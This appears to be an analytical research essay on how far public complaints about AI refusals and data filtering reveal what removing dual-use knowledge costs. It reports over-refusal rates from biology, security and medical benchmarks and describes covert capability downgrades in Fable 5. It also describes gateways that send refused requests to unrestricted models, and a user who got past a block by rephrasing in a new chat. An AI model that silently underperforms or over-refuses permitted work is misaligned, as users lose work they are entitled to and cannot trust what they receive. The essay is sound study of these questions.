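| Evo 2 and ESM3-open | Only with laboratory data or specialist tests | Other biological models that kept viral data | Yes, including which groups of viruses |
| gpt-oss | Only if the user knows or checks the answer | No unfiltered version | Yes, but not the amount or the topics |

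The first condition is hardest to meet with text models. phil111 could recognize the errors about the sitcom because he or she already knew the cast. A virologist usually asks a model about something unfamiliar, so a confabulation can easily go unnoticed. Computer code is a partial exception because an engineer can run it. If a filtered model writes a detection rule for Log4Shell that misses a test attack, the engineer will see that the rule failed but still won't know why.

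Finding a good comparison is hard too. Users compared gpt-oss with Gemma 3, Mistral Small and o4-mini, which differ from gpt-oss in design and training as well as in their data. The comparison model's training data may also have been filtered. Maiwald and colleagues cite the technical reports for Gemma 3 and Llama 3 as examples of how widely developers filter pretraining data. If two models lack the same virology papers, a user who tries both will conclude that the question is difficult. EleutherAI's pairs of filtered and unfiltered models would solve this problem, but they are research models that professionals are unlikely to use for daily work.

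Disclosure is the easiest condition for a company to meet, and OpenAI partly met it with one sentence about CBRN filters in its model card. That sentence doesn't help users much. A toxicologist who gets a wrong answer about a pesticide can't tell from the model card whether the filter treated pesticides as chemical weapons. The Evo 2 team named the groups of viruses it left out, so a virologist can check before using the model whether a particular virus is likely to be affected.

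A professional could get better evidence by asking a model a few dozen questions from the filtered field, all with known answers, and then asking several other models the same questions. That is closer to running a benchmark than to making a complaint, and the professional would still have to decide which of the other models is the right comparison.

Another training technique might make the missing comparison possible. Maiwald and colleagues describe methods that confine dual-use knowledge to a small part of a model's parameters, which the developer can remove before release. One training run then produces two models, one with the knowledge and one without, and the developer could give the complete version to trusted users. Virologists with access to both could ask them the same question and see what the public version had lost.

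## Who complains in public and who stays silent

A virologist who does find a gap in a model's knowledge may tell nobody about it. The number of such losses that become public depends on four quantities:

public complaints = people affected × chance of noticing × chance of blaming the safeguard × chance of posting

Each chance applies only to the people who remain from the previous step. For example, the chance of posting is the share of people who post among those who noticed a problem and blamed a safeguard for it.

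### Equal losses, unequal traces

Suppose a safety classifier openly blocks 10,000 professionals, and a model with filtered training data gives false answers to another 10,000. All numbers in this example are invented.

| | Openly blocked | Given a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of noticing | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Chance of blaming the safeguard | 1 | 0.05 |
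| Chance of posting | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Public complaints | 190 | 1 |

The chance of posting is the same in both columns, so the whole difference comes from the two steps before it. Blocked users are 9.5 times as likely to notice a problem and, once they notice it, 20 times as likely to blame the safeguard.

Of the people who got false answers, 1,000 notice an error, but only 50 suspect that a safety measure caused it. The other 950 blame something else. If 2% of those 950 also post, they add 19 complaints that the model makes things up, which readers would have no reason to connect with filtering.

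The single complaint is only an average, and if people decide independently whether to post, there is a 37% chance that nobody does. So if the real chances are similar to these, a filtered model could mislead thousands of professionals without a single public complaint about the filter.

Nobody knows how likely blocked users are to complain in public, so it is risky to estimate the number of people affected from the number of complaints. A reader who sees 190 complaints and assumes that 2% of blocked users post will infer that about 10,000 were blocked. If only 0.2% post, the number is about 100,000.

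### The hidden limits in Fable 5

The silent downgrades in Fable 5 are the best-documented case of a safeguard that users were unlikely to notice. Anthropic disclosed them on page 13 of the model's 319-page system card, a safety document. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the original passage, which Anthropic has since replaced.

The limits applied to requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that prepare and run pretraining or designing chips for machine learning. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well. The limits would "not be visible to the user," unlike the fallback for cybersecurity and biology.

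Anthropic listed three ways of doing this. It could alter the prompt, use a steering vector to push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or do additional training that changes few of the weights. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the launch announcement left AI development out of its list of subjects covered by Fable's classifiers. According to the post, the announcement also promised to tell users whenever a fallback occurred, so someone who read only the announcement would have expected a notice.

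Researchers found the paragraph and began to object within hours of the release on June 9. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling." Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, mocked the idea of a model that helps with cancer research until the work involves AI. Goldman notes that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic.

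Anthropic backed down on June 10. Willison (2026) quotes its statement in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*: "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right." Anthropic said it would now send flagged requests about AI development to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as it does with flagged biology requests. The next day it revised the system card to match.

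The critics quoted by Goldman, Willison and Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* were reacting to the paragraph, not to bad answers they had received. This is consistent with users being unlikely to notice the limits, but it isn't strong evidence of that, because the limits had been in place for only about a day and affected very few requests.

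A comment under the LessWrong post is more direct. After Anthropic made the limits visible, the commenter asked Fable to check and repair some doubtful mathematics in a published machine learning paper, and saw a notice that Opus 4.8 had taken over. The commenter found the work good enough that "I would not know without explicit notice." This is one person's experience, and an answer from Opus 4.8 isn't the same as a deliberately weakened answer from Fable. But the commenter was checking mathematics, and so was presumably better placed than most users to notice a decline in quality.

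The limits restricted the model's behaviour, so the episode isn't an example of missing knowledge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the original limits as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities," meaning that they acted while the model was in use, so Anthropic could replace them within days. They resembled data filtering only to the user, who in both cases gets a fluent but worse answer without notice.

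Anthropic said it hid the limits because people can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust takes time. It said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. According to the LessWrong post, some automated attacks try many versions of a forbidden request and use each block as feedback for the next attempt. The notice that lets legitimate users complain therefore also helps attackers.

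Anthropic warned that the visible version might produce more false positives, so the change probably increased both the number of people affected and their chance of noticing. Anyone who judged the two versions by complaints about blocked requests would conclude that Anthropic had made things worse, although users had asked for the change. Lambert preferred the visible version, writing in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that he can now easily test Fable in his own work and "know if I'm restricted."

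Users may not notice a block even when it isn't hidden. Companies that build products on Claude can have a weaker model automatically answer blocked requests. The data returned to the company's software records the switch, but users learn of it only if the company chooses to show it.

### Blaming the wrong cause

People who notice a problem still need information to connect it with the right cause. A change to a thyroid drug in Israel is a close parallel. Eltroxin had been on sale there for three decades when its composition changed in February 2011. According to *Pharmacovigilance in Israel* (Schwartzberg, Berkovitch and colleagues, 2017), health professionals began hearing about symptoms of underactive and overactive thyroids, but didn't attribute them to the new formula because they didn't know about it. Only some of the cases reached the health ministry.

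The ministry eventually told the company to alert doctors and patients, and the affair drew intense media coverage. By January 2012 the ministry had received 800 reports. Users of a model with undisclosed filtering are much like the Israeli doctors before the warning, since they may see many errors without knowing that the training data was filtered.

Publicity can also make people blame a change that did them no harm. In 2017 New Zealand switched 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted the reports of side effects sent to the national monitoring centre. The centre received an average of 6 a month before any news coverage, about 26 while newspapers were covering patients' complaints, and about 79 during a later series of television stories.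 Between the newspaper and television stories, reports fell back to around the level before any coverage.

Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the television stories had mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24 a month. MacKrill and colleagues interpret the increase as a nocebo effect, in which people who expect harm from a medicine feel worse or blame it for common symptoms. Some patients may instead have had real side effects all along and learned from television where to report them. The number of reports can't show which explanation is right, but it rose thirteenfold while the medicine stayed the same.

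France had a far larger surge in 2017, when a new formula of the thyroid drug Levothyrox came out amid wide media coverage. Patients sent in about 32,000 reports, or 42% of all adverse drug events collected that year. *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums* cites a study that found no pharmacological explanation.

The formula for complaints therefore needs a second term, for people whom the safeguard never affected:

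mistaken complaints = people unaffected × chance of wrongly blaming the safeguard × chance of posting

This term hardly matters for an open block, because the notice identifies the cause, but it can matter a great deal when the safeguard gives no notice. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a million users have lost nothing to a data filter, but one in 1,000 of them blames it for an ordinary mistake. If 2% of those people post, there will be 20 mistaken complaints, compared with one justified complaint in the earlier example.

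The news about Fable 5 made such mistakes more likely, because people who know that a company has been willing to weaken answers secretly may suspect it of doing so whenever they get a bad answer. Schirano's accusation of sabotage may be one of these mistakes.

### Why some people post and others leave

No published study appears to have examined who posts about AI refusals. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) summarises the nearest research, several user studies which found that people generally prefer a refusal that includes an explanation and an alternative over a bare denial. The studies don't show whether a bare denial makes people more likely to complain in public.

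Another commenter on the LessWrong post was discussing how to build a tool for sorting software bugs when Fable flagged the conversation as a cybersecurity violation. The commenter opened a new chat, explained what had happened and got full help. The commenter lost perhaps a few minutes, but found the rejection "very jarring" and even a little offensive, was surprised to feel that way, and told other people about it. A confident wrong answer might have wasted far more time without offending anyone.

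The economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when a product gets worse, customers can leave, which he called exit, or use voice, which he defined as an attempt "to change, rather than escape from," a bad situation. Parents who dislike a school, for example, can move their child or complain to the principal. Hirschman saw that when competition gives customers somewhere else to go, they have less reason to complain, but their complaints carry more weight with the company.

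Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) turned this into a mathematical model in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*. Complaining takes effort, and the company can respond with a concession. If the customer and the company will never deal with each other again, the company has no reason to concede, so the customer has no reason to complain. If they expect to continue, a concession can be worthwhile for the company, especially if it has little competition and so earns more from each customer it keeps. The model therefore predicts more complaints in markets that one company dominates.

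To test the prediction, Gans and colleagues collected several million tweets to or about seven large American airlines over two years and compared them with official records of delays. When an airline's flights in a city became less punctual, it received more tweets from people there. The increase was larger where the airline dominated the airport. Airlines were also more likely to answer customers who mentioned a frequent flyer programme, and people who got an answer were more likely to tweet at the airline again.

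If AI users behave like airline passengers, they should complain most about models that they can't easily replace. Fable 5 was hard to replace at its release, when Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, wrote that it outperformed almost every other public model he had used. As competitors catch up, users blocked by the same classifier should complain less and leave more often. A fall in complaints from biologists could then mean either that the classifier had improved or that the biologists had switched to other models.

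Unhappy customers often leave without complaining. In an eBay study that Gans and colleagues mention, Nosko and Tadelis found that buyers with worse experiences were less likely to buy on the site again. Many of those experiences never appear in a seller's profile, according to Chicago Booth's *Making bid for more accurate eBay seller profiles*, because leaving negative feedback takes more effort than staying silent and has led to at least one lawsuit against a buyer.

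People who post tend to have strong opinions. *The polarity of online reviews* (Schoenmueller, 2020) uses more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms, along with experiments and surveys, to show that customers with extreme evaluations are more likely to write a review. This makes reviews less informative about everyone else. We would therefore expect public complaints about AI refusals to cover absurd blocks and emergencies much more than the experience of a toxicologist who gets slightly worse answers from a fallback model every day, even though the toxicologist may lose more over a year.

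Drug safety is unusual because researchers can estimate how much goes unreported. They monitor a group of patients intensively and check how many of the reactions they find also reached the voluntary reporting system. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of reactions had gone unreported, so there was about one report for every 17 reactions. In the middle half of the studies, the unreported share ranged from 82% to 98%, or from about one report for every 6 reactions to one for every 50.

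Severity made less difference than one might expect. In five general practice studies, the median was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones, but in five hospital studies it was 95% for the more serious reactions too. These percentages don't apply directly to AI, because filling in an official form is different from posting on X. But even if AI complaints had a similar median, a ninefold range would make it nearly impossible to estimate the number of people affected from the number of posts.

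### What inflates the public record

Complaints peak when a company launches a model, partly because the safeguards are often at their worst then. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic a month before Fable 5 came out, called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch." The day after the release, a journalist at Understanding AI asked Fable "What is protein?" and was moved to Opus 4.8. By the time the journalist's article appeared, Fable was answering the question normally.

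People also pay more attention to anything new. In *Comparative Analysis of Drugs Frequently Suspected of Causing Adverse Drug Reactions*, voluntary reports often concerned drugs that were new to the market or had been in the news. Many people try out a new model to find its limits, and they post what they find even if they never needed the answer. Complaints from launch week therefore overstate the trouble a professional would have with the same model a few months later.

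A few well-known people can make up much of what looks like a general outcry. Lambert and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, appear in the articles by Goldman and Understanding AI, and the LessWrong post also links to their comments, so counting articles means counting the same critics several times.

How prominent people are may also influence whether their complaints get results. Anthropic estimated that its limits on AI development affected 0.03% of traffic, and it changed them in about a day. Fable had blocked almost everything for biologists, who waited until August for an improvement that still excluded most professional work. Part of the difference is technical, since adding a notice is easier than training a classifier to recognise harmless biology. But the AI researchers also had large audiences, and many were Anthropic's former colleagues, competitors or customers.

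Some complainants have something to sell. Cisco sells security products and data centre equipment, and its security research arm, Talos, argues in a post that defenders face a "safety penalty" whenever a model refuses legitimate work. Talos recommends that they run models on their own hardware, rent capacity from a provider that adds no refusals, or keep an unrestricted model in reserve. It acknowledges the cost and difficulty of each option, but it gives no figure for how often models refuse security work, and its main example is Hugging Face's experience in July.

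Cisco Talos also describes that case more dramatically than Hugging Face did, saying that the switch to an open-weight model delayed the response to the attack. Hugging Face gave no figure for lost time. Hugging Face also has an interest, since its business depends on open-weight models, though it didn't argue against safeguards on commercial ones.

Much of the commentary on Fable 5 reflects the same interest. Lambert works on open models, and *Open platforms beat power plays*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, uses the episode to argue that businesses and governments want AI that nobody else can switch off. Complaints from interested parties can still be true, and companies that work with open models may know more about the alternatives. But the interest affects which refusals become public, because a company with a product to offer has a reason to write up a blocked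 request carefully and promote the result.

Finally, some people who say they were blocked unfairly may have been blocked correctly. Someone who wants to break into a computer has a reason to claim, both to the model and in a later complaint, that they were testing its defences. The public usually sees only the complaint, often without the exact request, and nobody has estimated how many of the blocks were justified.

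### Losses that leave no trace

Many professionals can't publicly describe the work a model refused to help with. A firm that investigates break-ins for clients can rarely publish the clients' logs, whereas Hugging Face could describe its case because it was itself the victim. A researcher who has found an unpatched flaw normally keeps it secret until there is a fix. Physicians must protect their patients' privacy, which may be one reason the complaints about medical questions include no account of a specific patient. It can't be the only reason, because a doctor could describe the question without identifying anybody.

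Technical workarounds hide refusals too. Cisco Talos recommends, among other arrangements, a gateway that detects refusals from a commercial model and automatically sends those requests to a smaller, unrestricted one. An analyst behind such a gateway may never see a refusal to complain about, however often the commercial model blocks the work. The organisation still pays for the second system and gets weaker answers on some of its hardest problems.

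Other people stop using the model. The LessWrong post reports that the writer's friends in AI safety research couldn't tell whether their work would trigger the hidden limits, so almost all were very hesitant to use Fable. Those who stayed away lost a strong model's help without getting a bad answer from it. Even Anthropic's records wouldn't show this loss, because people who avoid the model send no requests.

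A safeguard can also seem to improve because users leave. Suppose a classifier blocks 1,000 biologists in its first month and half of them give up on the model. If nothing else changes, it will block about 500 in the second month, and complaints will fall by half. The biologists who remain will be those with the most patience, those with the fewest alternatives, and those whose work seldom triggers the classifier.

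### The missing denominator

A count of complaints means little without the number of people or requests that could have produced them. If a model with one million users attracts 10 complaints in a month and, a year later, has four million users and attracts 30, the count has tripled but the rate has fallen from 10 per million users to 7.5. The rise in reports on GitHub up to April 2026 could likewise reflect more users or requests rather than a higher rate of complaints.

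Drug safety researchers can often compare the number of reports with the number of prescriptions. Reports of serious drug reactions to the US Food and Drug Administration rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005. According to *Why are there deadly drugs?*, they grew four times faster than outpatient prescriptions, so an increase in prescribing can't explain most of the rise. The comparison still doesn't show whether the drugs were causing more harm or people had become more willing to report it.

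The number of users may be the wrong denominator for complaints about AI models, because some people now send far more requests than others. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks one request in 1,000. Someone who types 20 questions a day will get a false refusal about once every 50 days, while someone whose programming agent sends 2,000 requests a day will get about two every day. As people move from chatting to using agents, complaints per user can rise steeply even if the classifier is no less accurate.

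Comparing complaints between professions also requires knowing how many people in each field use the model for work near the safeguard's boundary, and how often. Programmers far outnumber virologists, and they already report faults on GitHub, where anyone can read them. Virologists might therefore have the worse problem even if programmers posted a hundred complaints and virologists posted two.

AI companies hold most of the data on requests and refusals, but customers could collect some of it too. Cisco Talos advises security teams to start by auditing how often their models refuse. A team that recorded every request and refusal could calculate a refusal rate for its own work, which would include refusals that nobody complained about publicly.

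## How complaints compare with measured refusal rates

Researchers can measure refusal rates, which complaints alone can't provide, by sending the same requests to many models and counting the refusals. In 2026, three groups did this for biology, and others did it for computer security and medicine. Their results help show whether models refuse legitimate work as often as complaints suggest, and whether the most criticised models refuse the most.

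### The same task with a riskier target

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 141 requests about protein design, in 47 sets of three. Within each set, only the target changes. In one set, the user wants to design a protein that binds tightly to another protein. The benign version targets a human protein, the borderline version targets one from the tuberculosis bacterium, and the dual-use version targets a bacterial toxin that the US government regulates.

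The team sent each request five times to 19 models in May 2026, and other language models judged the replies. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of the benign requests, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% and GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%. Thirteen of the 19 models refused 6% or less.

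These figures support the complaints about Opus 4.7, some of which were about blocked work in computational structural biology. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, refused only 33.3% of the benign requests. Both models refused every dual-use request, so on this test Opus 4.7 refused more harmless requests and almost no additional risky ones.

Refusal rates also varied greatly by task. Anthropic's four models together refused 10.1% of benign requests to predict a protein's structure and 83.6% of benign requests to design an enzyme. Two biologists who used the same model for different tasks could therefore give opposite but accurate accounts of it.

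Weidener and colleagues argue that the overall refusal rate misranks models because it counts good and bad refusals alike. They prefer a score called Youden's J:

J = share of dual-use requests refused − share of benign requests refused

A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or nothing. Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate but scored only 0.038, because it refused benign requests almost as often as dual-use ones. Grok 4.20, from xAI, ranked seventh by refusal rate but had the best score, 0.787. It refused 81.7% of dual-use requests and 3.0% of benign ones. The score fell from 0.667 for Opus 4.6 to 0.234 for Opus 4.7.

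This score counts refusing the dual-use requests as correct, which many biologists would dispute. A protein that binds to a toxin might become an antidote, and the team gave these requests a legitimate research context. The team also wrote 15 requests with an openly harmful aim. When those replace the dual-use requests in the formula, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from 0.132 to 0.922. Opus 4.7 stays at 0.234, because its low score comes from refusing benign work.

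### Routine research and concealed hazards

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested models as agents, which work through a task using files and software. Its 61 routine tasks come from published research. One is to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenom. The 46 "red-team" tasks are invented and conceal a hazard. For example, a user asks for help producing a protein, and only the attached sequence shows that it is a toxin.

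The team ran every task three times on 16 combinations of model and agent software. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on red-team tasks, and nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often. Combinations that refused more of one kind also refused more of the other (correlation 0.91). The team concludes that the safeguards react to wording more than to the underlying biology.

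The design explains some of this. Many routine tasks contain words such as "pathogen", and the experts wrote the red-team tasks to avoid obvious warning signs. The routine tasks are therefore hard for a classifier to judge, and a typical biologist would probably get fewer refusals.

The study also counts blocks by the provider's filter separately from refusals by the model. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model declined another 4%. The model might have declined more without the filter, since it had no chance to decline the blocked tasks. When the team asked GPT-5.5 only to judge whether each task was acceptable, the filter again blocked 40%, and the model rejected another 20%.

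Some of the people measuring refusals are also complaining about them. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, which announced the benchmark, quotes co-author Patrick Boyle on using leading models for bioengineering: "my daily experience is one of frustration." Weidener and colleagues had also run into refusals in their own work. Counting refusals on a fixed set of tasks limits how much this frustration can affect the result, though it could still influence which tasks the researchers choose.

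### Harmless questions near the boundary

SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, took a different approach. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, had 15 experts write 542 questions in three groups:

- 249 questions seek information that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as how to evade the screening of DNA orders. A model should refuse them for almost everyone.
- 149 concern dual-use research. A model should refuse them for the general public but answer verified scientists.
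- 144 are harmless. They include 60 that come close to a dangerous subject, such as one about which cell-death pathways viruses commonly activate.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 models, putting each question to each model ten times. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, and the paper calls the refusal of legitimate science "a minority failure mode for most general access models." The main exceptions were Anthropic's most heavily safeguarded models, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 answering 76.3% and Opus 4.7 answering 78.7%. These two mostly refused questions close to a dangerous subject.

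That conclusion depends on how the experts sorted the questions. If a virologist without verified access asks one of the 149 dual-use questions and the model refuses, the benchmark counts the refusal as correct. But the virologist may have had a good reason to ask, and would call it a false refusal.

Like complaints, measured refusal rates can go out of date within weeks. When the team retested four models on July 2, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the two hazardous groups had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3%. Refusal rates on harmless questions changed by no more than about two percentage points.

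The two benchmarks sometimes disagree sharply about the same model. The table uses the first round of BioTIER results:

| Model | Benign requests refused (RefusalBench) | Harmless questions refused (BioTIER) | Hazardous questions refused (BioTIER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | About 2% or less | Under 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 21.3% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | About 2% or less | 67.2% |
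| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 23.7% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | About 2% or less | 45.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 2% to 5% | 80.2% |

The difference for GPT-5.5 may come from the tasks, since designing a protein is closer to laboratory work than answering a question about one. The results for Kimi K2.6 are harder to explain, because it refused almost all the harmless design requests in one study but fewer than a third of the hazardous questions in the other. Neither paper discusses this discrepancy, so it would be unwise to draw conclusions about Kimi from either figure alone.

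### Computer security

The closest equivalent for security work is *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 2,390 requests from a competition in which American college students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, but 43.8% of those about system hardening (making a computer harder to attack) and 34.3% of those about malware analysis. No model refused a request to analyse logs.

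Models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. This fits the practitioners' complaints that particular terms trigger blocks, though requests with those words may also have been riskier. Models also refused 21.8% of requests stating that the work was authorised, compared with 13.7% of the same requests reworded to remove that statement.

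The study can't show whether the complaints of 2026 are accurate, because the three models it tested (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) date from 2024, before the classifiers that people now complain about. The researchers also counted vague, generic advice as a refusal, so their refusal rates include more than outright refusals.

No comparable study appears to have tested Fable 5 or Opus 5.5 on ordinary defensive work. Anthropic tells people who use Fable models for routine security tasks to "expect high fallback rates," but doesn't give a number. Complaints that these models block security work are therefore plausible, but nobody outside the company can say how often it happens.

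The audits that Cisco Talos recommends could help fill this gap if security teams sorted their requests by task and counted refusals again after each model update. An average refusal rate of 5% could include a rate of 40% on malware analysis. Such figures from several firms would be better evidence than any number of complaint posts.

### Clinical questions

A benchmark from July provides the specific blocked cases in medicine that the complaints lacked. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) counted refusals separately from wrong answers. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of questions modelled on the US medical licensing exam and 12.4% of text questions at the level of specialist exams. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 refused 0.4% or less on the same tests.

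Of the refused licensing questions, 92.3% came from the part of the exam that covers basic science, which suggests that the safeguard affected medical students more than doctors asking about patients. The rare-disease test was an exception. In this clinical task, the model has to list ten likely diagnoses based on a patient's symptoms. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases, and it still refused 1,011 of them after the researchers removed the sentence that described the model as a clinical support system.

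The licensing questions that Fable 5 refused were not especially hard. It got no credit for 258 questions, mostly because it refused them. The other three models all answered 215 of those correctly. When Fable 5 did answer, it was right 96.6% of the time.

The researchers connected to Fable 5 directly and had no fallback model for blocked questions. In Anthropic's own app, Opus 4.8 would normally have answered those questions, and it scored 95.0% on the licensing test. Someone using the app to study for the exam would therefore have lost very little, even though the refusal rate sounds serious.

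These tests came before Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier in August. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), published that month, reports that Fable 5 refused three of 610 conversations about mental health. Opus 5 refused ten, mostly questions about psychiatric drugs and clinicians' requests about patient care. Mental health is too different from basic biology for these low refusal rates to show how much the update helped.

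Other developers' models rarely refuse medical questions. In *HealMed* (2026), which covers nine languages, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of open-ended questions and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. GPT-4o, an older model, refused none in English but 2% in Zulu. Complaints from English-speaking physicians would not show that difference.

### What a developer's average conceals

The average that Anthropic gave for Fable 5, a fallback in under 5% of sessions, could conceal far higher rates in particular fields. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people start a million sessions in a day:

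| Subject | Sessions | Share with a fallback | Sessions with a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 20,000 | 90% | 18,000 |
| Security | 30,000 | 60% | 18,000 |
| Everything else | 950,000 | 0.5% | 4,750 |
| All sessions | 1,000,000 | 4.1% | 40,750 |

Anthropic could truthfully report an overall rate below 5% even if nine in ten biology sessions ended up with a weaker model. If biology made up 2% of all sessions, those cases would add only 1.8 percentage points to the overall rate. To judge the biologists' complaints, we would need the rate for biology sessions, which Anthropic didn't publish.

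Counting sessions also doesn't show how much work is affected, because a session with one fallback in 100 requests counts the same as a session in which every request goes to the weaker model.

Anthropic reported in August that biology fallbacks had fallen by about 85%, but this figure has a similar weakness. Suppose 850 of every 1,000 fallbacks had involved patients and students, and the other 150 virologists. Anthropic could have achieved the whole reduction by ending fallbacks for the patients and students, without helping any virologists. The real update may have been fairly close to this, since Anthropic kept its restrictions on professional research.

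### The saponin test and expert interviews

The September comparison on bede.im is a complaint that includes a small measurement. Constantinides and Quick asked how saponin works and why the method works best in very salty conditions. They chose the second question partly because little had been published about the mechanism. Quick, an expert in the method, graded the reports.

| Model | Grade at high effort | Grade at maximum effort |
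|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 75% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 70% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75% | Not tested |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 70% | Not available |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Refused | Not tested |

The test shows that Opus 5.5 refused a legitimate question that several open-weight models could answer well, but not how often it refuses such questions, because the researchers asked only one. The grades are also uncertain. One person wrote the question and graded the answers, and the post doesn't mention hiding the models' names. Changing the effort setting raised DeepSeek's grade by 25 points, more than the largest gap between models at the same setting.

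We also don't know what triggered the block. The models could search the web, so a search result may have triggered it. But the refused attempt cost only $0.02, compared with $2.15 for Opus 5's full report, so the block probably came before the model had read much.

Interviews can include scientists who would never post a complaint, but they provide less precise evidence. The *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, reports that interviews "suggest that model safeguards often restrict benevolent use." But NTI doesn't state how many people raised the problem or how often they encountered it. The interviews ended in early April, so they can't reflect experience with Opus 4.7 or Fable 5.

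### Whether the most criticised models refuse most

Measured refusal rates largely support complaints that Claude was unusually strict about biology, at least for the models available in spring 2026. Anthropic's models had four of the five highest overall refusal rates in RefusalBench, and Wintermute and colleagues found that its Opus models refused the most on both routine and red-team tasks. They also refused more harmless questions than other companies' models in BioTIER.

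OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused a large share of legitimate work in the first two studies but almost none of the harmless questions in the third. This could mean that scientists designing proteins have good reason to complain, while students asking textbook questions do not.

Kimi K2.6 doesn't fit the pattern. It had the highest refusal rate in RefusalBench, yet complaints about it are hard to find. Perhaps few biologists with a public following use it, or perhaps the much lower rate in BioTIER is closer to what biologists experience. We can't tell without knowing how many biologists use each model.

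The comparison is weakest for Fable 5, which drew the loudest criticism, because none of the three biology benchmarks includes it. The medical tests confirm that in July it refused far more than its predecessors, but they don't cover professional laboratory work. For computer security, the available measurements are too old to rank the models that people now complain about.

### Wrong answers that count as answers

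Neither the complaints nor any of these refusal rates detect when a model answers a question without knowing the answer. Marshall and colleagues count a reply as an answer if it contains the kind of information the user requested, even if that information is inaccurate. A model whose developer had filtered virology out of its training data could invent an answer to every harmless virology question and have a refusal rate of zero on those questions.

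The same model could appear dangerous on the hazardous questions, because its made-up answers would count as failures to refuse. This is a problem for Marshall and colleagues, who recommend removing the most hazardous category of information from training data. Their grading rules can also produce the opposite error, because they count a generic reply as a refusal even if the model could not have given a more specific one.

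Weidener and colleagues record responses stating that the model can't do a task, but this misses any gap in knowledge that a response doesn't mention. Okonkwo and colleagues come closer to detecting such gaps by checking answers against a key, which would count a confabulation as an error. But a wrong answer wouldn't show whether a filter had removed the knowledge or the model had never learned it.

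## How far complaints should change an estimate of removal costs

Complaints about refusals are evidence that removing knowledge would be costly only to the extent that people would complain less if removal were cheap. A likelihood ratio expresses this. It divides the probability of seeing the complaints if removal is costly by the probability of seeing them if removal is cheap:

odds after = odds before × P(complaints if costly) ÷ P(complaints if cheap)

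"Costly" here means that professionals would lose many correct answers they need and can't easily get elsewhere. All the probabilities below are invented, because nobody has measured them.

### Refusals and documented gaps

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that removal is costly. Suppose also that the chance of seeing complaints like those of 2026 is 90% if removal is costly and 85% if it is not. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so seeing the complaints should raise that person's estimate from 50% to about 51%.

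The two probabilities are close because the complaints come from refusals, and a safety classifier blocks the same questions either way. A biologist who can't ask Fable 5 about mitochondria will be annoyed whether or not a data filter would have removed anything about mitochondria. The first probability is slightly higher because professionals who depend heavily on dual-use knowledge would probably ask about it more often, and so be blocked more often.

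A documented gap in a model known to be filtered is much stronger evidence. Suppose someone shows that the filtered model gets a virology question wrong while a comparable unfiltered model gets it right. If the chance of such a report is 0.6 when removal costs are high and 0.1 when they are low, the ratio is 6, and the belief that costs are high rises from 50% to about 86%. The 0.1 reflects the chance that someone finds an isolated gap, which filtering may leave even when removal costs are low.

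| Starting belief that removal is costly | After complaints about refusals | After a documented gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 60% |
| 50% | 51% | 86% |
| 80% | 81% | 96% |

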